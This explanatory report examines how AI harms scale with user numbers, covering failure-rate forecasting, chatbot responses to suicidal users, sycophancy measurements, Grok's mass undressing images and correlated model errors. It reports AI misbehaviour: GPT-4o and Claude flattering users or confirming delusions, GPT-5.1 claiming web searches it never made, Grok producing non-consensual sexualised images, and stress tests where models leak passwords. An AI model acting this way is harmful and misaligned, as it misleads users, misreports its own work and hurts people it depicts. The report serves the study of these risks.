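Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real users' prompts from a set marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the highest probability among 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250 others.

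Their analysis explains why the method can err in either direction. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, which fits what Jones and colleagues found. The forecast is too low when the test is missing a rare kind of query.

Suppose a model fails far more often in Welsh than in English, and one query in 5,000 is in Welsh. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of including no Welsh, but a million queries would include about 200 in Welsh. A line fitted to the English queries can't predict how the model will do on the Welsh ones. Jones and colleagues generated the queries on each topic from a single set of instructions, so their queries may have varied less than real ones do.

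Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But when they removed a safeguard from the training and used a fixed set of test prompts, the forecasts improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They trained only models of up to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

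Angell and colleagues replace the one-sentence measure with an estimate of the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, then weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the altered one. Their estimates match those from ordinary repeated sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals.

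Their results also show how much a single test can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it responded harmfully to 74% of them at least once.

The wording of a request mattered too. Angell and colleagues had another model reword requests much as different users might, without trying to trick the target model. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the worst of 25 rewordings raised it from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A model with a billion users will receive far more wordings of the same request than any developer has tried.

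Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the rest, and the forecasts were reliable. However, versions of the same request could appear in both groups, so this was an easier test than Schwarzer and Niekum's.

#### Replaying real conversations

A developer can measure how often common failures occur by counting them. OpenAI takes conversations with an older model, has the new model write the next reply, and checks how often it misbehaves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release. But the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

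The full study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), also reports some large errors. For GPT-5.4, the worst forecast was 21 times too low. The researchers still consider traditional stress tests crucial for rare, severe failures, because those tests can focus on situations that hardly ever arise in ordinary use.

Other methods can measure much rarer events, but in narrower settings. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion that a very small model will produce a particular word or fragment next. The best of their methods depended on whether they penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

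In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a response exceeds a given severity. This is closer to Kaplan and Garrick's risk curves, but the severe responses here are excessively long or repetitive ones, which waste computing power. The prompts are artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often these failures happen in real use.

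None of these methods can yet rule out a rare, severe failure in a model that answers billions of queries. For such a model, Röttger and colleagues' claim depends on knowing that even its worst possible answer would do little damage.

### Who uses a popular model, and for what?

A larger user base includes more people for whom a mistake could be fatal. Suppose the rice chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 contacts, and one user in 10,000 is ill enough for that answer to be fatal. If the two are independent, a fatal combination occurs once in a billion contacts. A trial with a million contacts would have a 0.1% chance of including one, while a service with a billion contacts a day would average one a day. The average damage per failure is the same in both, because the service's users are no more vulnerable than the trial's.

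A large user base also includes more people who want to do harm. If one person in a million would use a chatbot to plan a serious crime, a trial with 10,000 users has a 1% chance of including such a person, but a billion users would include about 1,000. These people can also repeat a request until the model complies, so the model's safeguards may fail for them much more often than average. Röttger and colleagues link the risks of highly capable models mainly to malicious use and the risks of reach to ordinary use, but a capable model that anyone can use has both kinds of risk.

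Determined criminals will look for a useful model even if it has few users, so the risk from them may depend more on whether a model is open to the public than on how popular it is. The number of users is a better guide to the risk for vulnerable people, who mostly don't choose a chatbot because of its flaws.

People also bring serious questions to AI products that aren't considered critical deployments. Anthropic says Claude may need more specific guidance on medical, legal and psychological advice, partly because it could be too cautious to be useful. If only 1% of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users asked a medical question in a given week, that would be 12 million people.

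A wrong answer to one of them could be fatal without any attacker or unusual malfunction. Each answer affects one person or a few, so this wouldn't be a catastrophe in Röttger and colleagues' sense. But the harm from a widely used model can still be severe for individual victims, even though Röttger and colleagues' examples of bias might suggest that it is mild.

### Updates that add tools

An update can make potential failures more severe for every user at once. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant that can read their email, and each makes one request a day. If one request in a million goes wrong, there are 100 failures a day, most of them poor summaries. An update then lets the assistant send and delete messages. There may still be 100 failures a day, but some now destroy correspondence or send a private message to the wrong person. With the same update and failure rate, a product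 with 40 users would have one failure in about 70 years.

New tools can also create new kinds of failure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and told the user it had done a search. This did little harm, but a model without a browser couldn't have done it. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's simulation underestimated this behaviour more than any other, with an estimate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 against an actual rate of 35.2, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

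OpenAI warns that old conversations may not show how people will use a model once it has a new tool. An update that makes failures more severe can therefore also make forecasts of the failure rate less reliable.

A developer can limit the damage by first giving the new tool to a small share of users, or by requiring approval for each action. Requiring approval limits the agent's autonomy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats as a design choice separate from the agent's capabilities.

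Röttger and colleagues' claim about reach alone is still literally true, because the new permissions make the failures worse. But a regulator who classified the assistant as widely used and low in severity would have been wrong once it received those permissions, even though the number of users hadn't changed.

### More checks where the stakes are high

Critical systems usually have more checks than consumer products, which works in the opposite direction. The 40 control rooms described earlier receive about 4.2 million instructions a year. If the model gets one in 100,000 wrong, it produces about 42 bad instructions a year. Software that blocks 99% of them before they reach the control rooms would let one through about every two and a half years. This check lowers the failure rate, whereas a person who catches errors after receiving them, like the payroll clerk, lowers the average damage.

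Some evidence suggests that people supervise high-stakes work more closely. In Anthropic's study, agents that retrieved patients' medical records had less autonomy than agents that sent meeting reminders. But this comparison doesn't show how many errors the supervisors catch.

To the extent that such checks work, they support Röttger and colleagues' distinction, because they make failures rare where they would do the most damage and leave common failures mainly where the stakes are low. But they don't protect someone at home who asks a consumer chatbot about chest pain, and an instruction that gets past the software in a control room can still black out a city.

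Wide use of a chatbot can even make critical systems safer if they run the same model. A failure that occurs once in 10 million queries would appear about 100 times a day in a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day, while the control rooms would take more than two years on average to encounter it. OpenAI already measures misbehaviour in real conversations after each release, as Williams and colleagues describe, so a developer might find and fix such a flaw before it reached the grid. But this works only for flaws that chatbot users can trigger, and it could miss those that appear only in tasks they rarely request, such as balancing a power grid.

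## How much harm do low failure rates cause across a very large user base?

The best-documented case is conversations with chatbots about suicide. A fraction of a percent of users have one in a given week, but across hundreds of millions of users that is more than a million people. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimate that chatbots responded badly in about 4 million such conversations with US users in 2025. It is far less certain how many people were harmed as a result, or how many the chatbots helped.

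### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's October 2025 statement *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

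The statement gives no headcounts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two shares into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. With the same shares, the numbers would be 1.8 million and 840,000 for the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI had by September 2026. But the 1.2 billion isn't limited to ChatGPT users, and the shares may have changed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives no new shares.

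The number of people who showed signs of suicidal planning over a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. A detector that finds most of them will also flag some harmless ones. Suppose 500 users in a million are in danger. A detector that finds 400 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users would flag about 900 people, more than half of them by mistake. The published share would be 0.09%, while the true share would be 0.05%. A stricter detector would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more who need help. OpenAI didn't say in its statement how often its detector makes either mistake.

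### From distress to harm

The 1.2 million are chatbot users in distress, and most may have been in distress before they opened the chatbot. Mental health symptoms occur in every society, as OpenAI points out, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are thinking about suicide. To estimate how many of the 1.2 million ChatGPT harmed, we would also need to know what share got a bad response and what share of those people the response left worse off.

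OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory responses in real conversations about self-harm and suicide by an estimated 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people who have such conversations each week received one response that mattered, a 3.5% rate would leave 42,000 people a week with an unsatisfactory one, and a 0.35% rate would leave 4,200.

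OpenAI did publish absolute rates for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the version released in August. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to make its models fail, so the results don't show that 9% of the 1.2 million people got a bad response. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* repeats that these error rates don't represent average traffic. Whether a response is bad is also partly a matter of opinion. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

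The evidence on the second number is largely individual cases, many of them now in court. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a ten-count complaint that includes negligence and public nuisance. It cites the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University.

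Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI already faced dozens of private suits.

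OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. Neither figure refutes the allegations, which concern unusual users. If 99 teenagers spend ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spends six hours, the average is still under 15 minutes.

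These are allegations, and no court had ruled on them. Even if the states prove every case, that will establish only that a chatbot can contribute to grave harm, not how often it does. A lawsuit also requires a victim or family who connects the harm to the chatbot and is willing to go to court. The number of lawsuits could therefore rise because ChatGPT became more dangerous, more people used it, or more lawyers took such cases.

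### More dangerous, or just more popular?

Counts of incidents reported in the news have the same ambiguity. Mengesha and colleagues try to resolve it by borrowing from epidemiology, where researchers also have to use incomplete reports to estimate how a disease spreads. They estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare how fast each has changed.

Their method begins with a monitoring question, which has the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For chatbots and self-harm, the four parts are:

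- the subject, which is conversations between US users and conversational AI systems
- the opportunity for harm, which arises when the user seeks support regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- the risk event, in which the system encourages such thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them
- the timeframe, which is a calendar year, here 2024 and then 2025

A small change in the question's wording can greatly change the answer. A count of teenagers who died would be far smaller than a count of conversations that went badly, and one could rise while the other fell.

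"Exposure" here means the number of opportunities for harm, counted as contacts of one kind rather than as distinct people. "Harm" is the number of those contacts that went wrong, whether or not anyone suffered. Harm per exposure is therefore the failure rate, and the calculation leaves out consequence severity.

#### Why they didn't just count incidents

Mengesha and colleagues first searched two public databases that collect news reports about AI. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching entries for 2024, each about one suicide. For 2025, they found 12 entries, which a language model judged to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each described many cases, one of which was about OpenAI's own figures on suicidal users. Comparing the yearly totals could therefore mislead a reader into thinking the harm had grown at least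 five-thousandfold.

The other database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, which left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. They treat such counts as a lower limit. Private conversations that go badly seldom make the news, and mandatory incident reporting covers few of them.

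#### How they reached 4 million

No one had published a complete count of the conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from partial sources. They took ChatGPT's worldwide weekly users, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots to add its competitors' users. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, as in OpenAI's statement.

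To estimate the bad responses, they worked out from OpenAI's test results how often its default model had responded badly. They used 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. Applying these rates to the conversations in each month gave the following totals:

| US users | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
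| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

A relevant conversation was therefore much less likely to go badly in 2025, but there were so many more of them that the number that went badly still rose.

#### The four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues classify each pair of trends as one of four trajectories:

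| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring, in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Possibly nothing new |

The case of chatbots and self-harm is classified as mitigating. This label describes only the direction of the two trends, so it can apply even when total harm is large and growing, as it is here. Total harm can also decrease when the label sounds worse. If exposure halves while harm per exposure rises by 50%, the trajectory is labeled concentrating, but total harm falls by a quarter.

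Mengesha and colleagues also calculate how firmly the evidence supports the label, because the estimates are uncertain. They judge that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They draw many sets of random values from these ranges and classify each set, which gives a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

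With the chosen ranges, roughly 82% of the draws came out as mitigating, more than the 58.6% weight suggests. The method moves some of the weight to "unclassifiable" because harm per exposure rose in some draws and fell in others. But the ranges are rough judgements, so a weight with a decimal place looks more precise than it is.

### How much the estimates can bear

In the random draws, harm and exposure are separate estimates, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by an assumed rate of bad responses. Dividing harm by exposure therefore gives back that rate. The finding that harm per exposure fell by nearly half summarizes how OpenAI's models did on OpenAI's tests, weighted by the number of conversations each month. If those tests are a poor guide to real conversations, better data on the number of users won't correct the finding.

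The tests are deliberately difficult, so 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high as counts of bad responses. If the real rate was a tenth of the test rate in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The trend would be the same, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust it more than the totals. But the trend is accurate only if the failure rate in ordinary conversations fell in the same proportion as in the tests.

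The evidence for the assumed falls in failure rate is mixed. The assumed fall from 20% to 8% in autumn 2025 is a 60% reduction, close to the 65% that OpenAI estimated for real conversations. The fall from 60% to 8%, between the older default model and the updated one, is an 87% reduction. But when clinicians compared 630 responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. Starting from 60%, that would leave a failure rate of 29% at the end of the year, not 8%. The clinicians and the automated tests used different standards, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but harm per exposure may have fallen less than the table shows.

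Comparing whole years also hides what happened within them. Under Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions, December 2025 had about 1.6 million relevant conversations and, at an 8% failure rate, about 130,000 bad responses, compared with a monthly average of 200,000 in 2024. At least about 3 million of the 4 million bad responses in 2025 must have come before August, at more than 400,000 a month. If the assumed rates are right, total harm rose steeply and then fell below its 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classification can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

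Applying OpenAI's figures to every chatbot adds further uncertainty. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so any error in assuming its competitors have the same rates matters more in 2025 than in 2024. The 0.15% figure covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a narrower category than seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. One user may also have several such conversations in a week, or one that continues for several weeks.

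The averages may also hide the people most at risk. Most of the well-known suicides allegedly linked to a chatbot were of teenagers. Many teenagers use companion apps such as Character.AI to talk to invented characters that tend to agree with them. These apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so their failure rate could be rising while the overall average falls. Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying teenagers and companion apps separately.

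### Harms avoided

A chatbot that persuades someone to call a friend or a helpline may prevent a death. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should look at net harm, which is the harm AI causes minus the harm it prevents by displacing other causes.

Relatively good data on self-driving cars show that total crashes can rise while the crash rate falls. US regulators recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. To find the net harm, an analyst would subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same trips, which is possible because people have driven similar routes for decades.

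The net effect is much harder to estimate for chatbots, because nobody can observe what a distressed user would have done without one. Some would have talked to a relative or a doctor, and some to no one. In an October 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. Even mediocre chatbots could bring a large benefit if many of these users had no other help, but chatbots could do harm without saying anything dangerous if many users had given up better help.

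Suppose the estimates for 2025 are right, and 8 million conversations went acceptably and 4 million badly. If one acceptable conversation in 10,000 prevented a serious injury and one bad conversation in 10,000 caused one, chatbots prevented 800 serious injuries and caused 400. If instead one bad conversation in 2,000 caused a serious injury, chatbots caused 2,000 while still preventing 800. Mengesha and colleagues estimate neither rate, so we can't tell from their figures whether chatbots did more harm than good.

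A net benefit wouldn't settle what OpenAI should do either. If a chatbot encouraged someone to self-harm, that person has a strong complaint even if it helped two strangers. A company that can reduce its bad responses without losing the good ones also has little reason not to.

### A bias towards agreement

Suicide is a serious matter in any single conversation, but Röttger and colleagues were more concerned about mild biases, whose effects they hadn't measured. There are now measurements from real conversations for one such bias, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

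In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with it from about a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form a distorted view of reality, adopt the model's moral judgements in place of their own, or let the model make personal decisions for them. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually could not see what the user did next.

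The most common severe form was potential for a distorted view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Claude rarely invented claims outright. Usually the user sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

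Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it had drafted, and typically regretted it. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 48,000 and 18,000 cases a day. The researchers consider the rates a lower bound, since a user who regrets a message may never return to say so.

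The classifications are less exact than the decimals make them look. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that would include moderate cases that Claude rated as severe. When fewer than one in 1,000 cases are truly severe, a small proportion of such mistakes could greatly distort the estimated share.

The rate also depends on what people use a chatbot for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of Claude's use. A chatbot that people use mostly for personal matters could have a considerably higher rate than Claude, and the figure of 76,000 would then be too low.

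Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers use such preferences to train models, so training could strengthen the models' bias toward these conversations for all users at once. Potentially disempowering conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the models or the users who send feedback may have changed.

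This is evidence that sycophancy harms some individuals. Röttger and colleagues had a somewhat different harm in mind, one that would come mainly from mild cases, such as a model letting a wrong statistic pass. It would be a continuing, low-level harm across a large population, with no event marking its start or end. The headline rates exclude mild cases, and a study of separate conversations can't show whether a whole society's beliefs have shifted. The rate of sycophancy also can't be used to estimate how common political slant or gender stereotypes are, and these may affect different people.

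### When the failure rate isn't low

For a few days in January 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had both a large audience and a very high failure rate. Anyone on the social network X could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. From late December, users asked it to undress people in real photographs, mostly women and in some cases children.

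Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour from Grok on X over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. The other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that two strangers had used Grok to undress her in a photograph taken at a bar, and that X never answered her complaint.

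Two other estimates cover longer periods. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They used AI models and manual checks to estimate that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days and classed 65% as sexualised. From this sample, it estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children.

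The first of these estimates equals about 8,300 an hour and the second about 11,400, so Oh's figure of 6,700 was probably not the peak. The three counts differ in method and in what they include. They also classify images by content, so they can't be used to tell whether the people pictured had consented. But even the lowest share, 41%, is more than 500 times the rate of severe reality distortion in Claude's conversations.

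The people in the photographs were often not Grok users, so counting users would have missed many of the victims. The users who made the images were also not a cross-section of Grok's audience. Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd*, an analysis of data from January 7, attributes a substantial share of the abuse to prolific posters. A small group of users can therefore cause much of the harm from a popular product, especially when the product does what they ask.

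Better safeguards might have prevented much of this. Abuse of ChatGPT and Google's image generator Nano Banana was far less visible, which the Centre for Information Resilience takes as a sign that even basic safeguards can work. Part of the difference may be that Grok posted its images in public, where researchers could count them. On January 8, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week, X barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither step applied to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private, according to Conger and colleagues.

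## When does one flaw cause many losses at the same time?

The sexualised images from Grok all came from one weakness in one product, but a user had to request each one. If thousands of companies use the same model for routine work, a single flaw could cause losses at all of them in the same week, even if no one intended harm. Losses can also coincide when a developer updates a model for every user at once, a provider's computers fail, or models from different companies make the same mistakes. Whether to measure exposure by counting users, firms or critical systems depends on the cause.

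### Four shared causes

Suppose 3,000 small firms do their bookkeeping with products from 50 suppliers, and all 50 products send their requests to one model. If the model misreads the dates on a common type of invoice, all 3,000 firms may file wrong tax returns for the same quarter. The number of firms matters here rather than the number of users, because a firm files one wrong return whether two or 20 people there use the product.

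*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of deployments. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents, led the report. One flaw would usually reach far fewer than 80% of deployments, since each provider runs several models with different weaknesses. Deployments can also share a flaw through a common application. Trout and colleagues mention a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer data.

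When a developer updates a chatbot, the number of users matters because each encounters the changed model separately. If the update also reaches business customers, their number matters too.

For an outage, the most important number is how many critical systems can't work without the provider. A six-hour chatbot outage would do more harm to a hospital network whose nurses no longer know how to sort referral letters than to a million people planning holidays, who can wait until the evening. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but it cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, by the estimates that Trout and colleagues cite. AI agents similarly depend on a few suppliers, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google providing roughly 60% of the cloud services they run on.

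Trout and colleagues say that most companies building applications keep a second provider's model ready in case the first fails. This helps in an outage, which everyone notices. It helps less with the misread invoices, because the books look normal and nobody has a reason to switch. The second model might also misread the same dates. In that case, the relevant count is again the number of firms, including those that use other models.

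### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled this mathematically in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still reduce overall welfare when they all use it, because their failures then coincide.

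In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of whether different language models fail in the same way. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

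On the first leaderboard, where every question had three wrong answers, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, which had more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

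Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The models studied date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are considerably more accurate. If the pattern has continued, the mistakes that today's models still make are even more alike.

The agreement rate does not measure how often two models fail together, which is what correlation means in the variance formula. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. They might both be wrong on 10 questions or on 80, and in either case they could give the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions. The rate is more informative when a company uses one model to check another, because a wrong answer passes the check if both models give it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too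 high for models less accurate than the grader, particularly those from the same company.

Random guessing may also be the wrong comparison. Two people who don't know the capital of Australia are both likely to say Sydney, even if they had different teachers. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any finding of too much agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the right one, and that better models may be more likely to choose them. Some of the agreement they found could therefore come from the questions.

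#### Ten forecasters that count as one and a half

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured failures that occur together in a smaller experiment. Ten agents running on one model bet on the answers to 50 questions in a simulated prediction market. The market was right 67.6% of the time, and a single agent alone was right 70.2% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but ten independent forecasters should have done clearly better than one.

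In separate runs, the correlation between the errors of two agents on the same model averaged 0.68. It was 0.83 for agents on Mistral's model and 0.59 for those on Llama. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the theoretical worry as perfectly correlated errors among institutions that share a model. The measured correlation is lower, presumably because a model's answers vary at random.

A correlation of 0.68 is still high enough to remove nearly all the benefit of using many agents. Ten agents with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones, where the divisor is the factor by which correlation increased the variance in the earlier formula. At 0.68, ten agents are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to less than 1.5. A company that asks the same model ten times and takes the majority answer is hardly better protected than one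 that asks once.

Some questions are hard for every forecaster, so even agents with nothing in common would show some correlation in their errors. The 0.68 figure comes from forecasting, and the correlation could be lower for tasks where mistakes are more random, such as typing errors in a long table.

#### What happens to job applicants?

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés and 20 models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a different model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have got none.

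Some of those 20% may have been unsuited to the job. But an applicant who is rejected because of a shared mistake can't solve the problem by applying elsewhere. The harm to that person depends on how many of the available employers use models that make the mistake.

In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, one at each firm, and the results were more favourable to applicants. Firms with the same model all made offers to the same people, who could accept only one, so the other firms moved down their lists. The same number of people found work, and those who did got jobs they preferred. Sending many applications also gave less of an advantage. With one shared model, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

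The firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, because they missed more of the best applicants. They did best with the newest model from each company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

A shared model can therefore change who loses without increasing how many lose, but only where something fixes the total, as the number of vacancies does here. Nothing similar limits how many bookkeeping firms can file a wrong tax return.

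### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

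OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because a small group of users had tried it and seemed to like it. Giving an update to a few people first is therefore a weak safeguard against flaws that people enjoy.

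Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week that spring, so exposure to this one flaw was very broad. OpenAI didn't say how many people used the faulty version or how many it harmed. For most users the harm was probably slight, such as too much praise for a mediocre poem. The same flattery could have been dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and OpenAI lists mental health and risky behaviour among its concerns. Users were exposed during the same few days, but how severely the flaw affected each of them depended on what they were discussing.

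When a developer runs a model on its own computers, a flaw spreads faster but is also quicker to remove. OpenAI could replace the model for everyone within about a day because it ran the model this way. If the flaw had been in a model that companies download and run themselves, the developer could have published a corrected version but not installed it for them.

### Why can't insurers pool these losses?

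Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million. It charges each firm $12,000 and collects $120 million, which would cover the claims in about 98% of years. Because the losses are independent, adding customers would make total claims vary less relative to the expected amount, so the insurer could charge a smaller margin.

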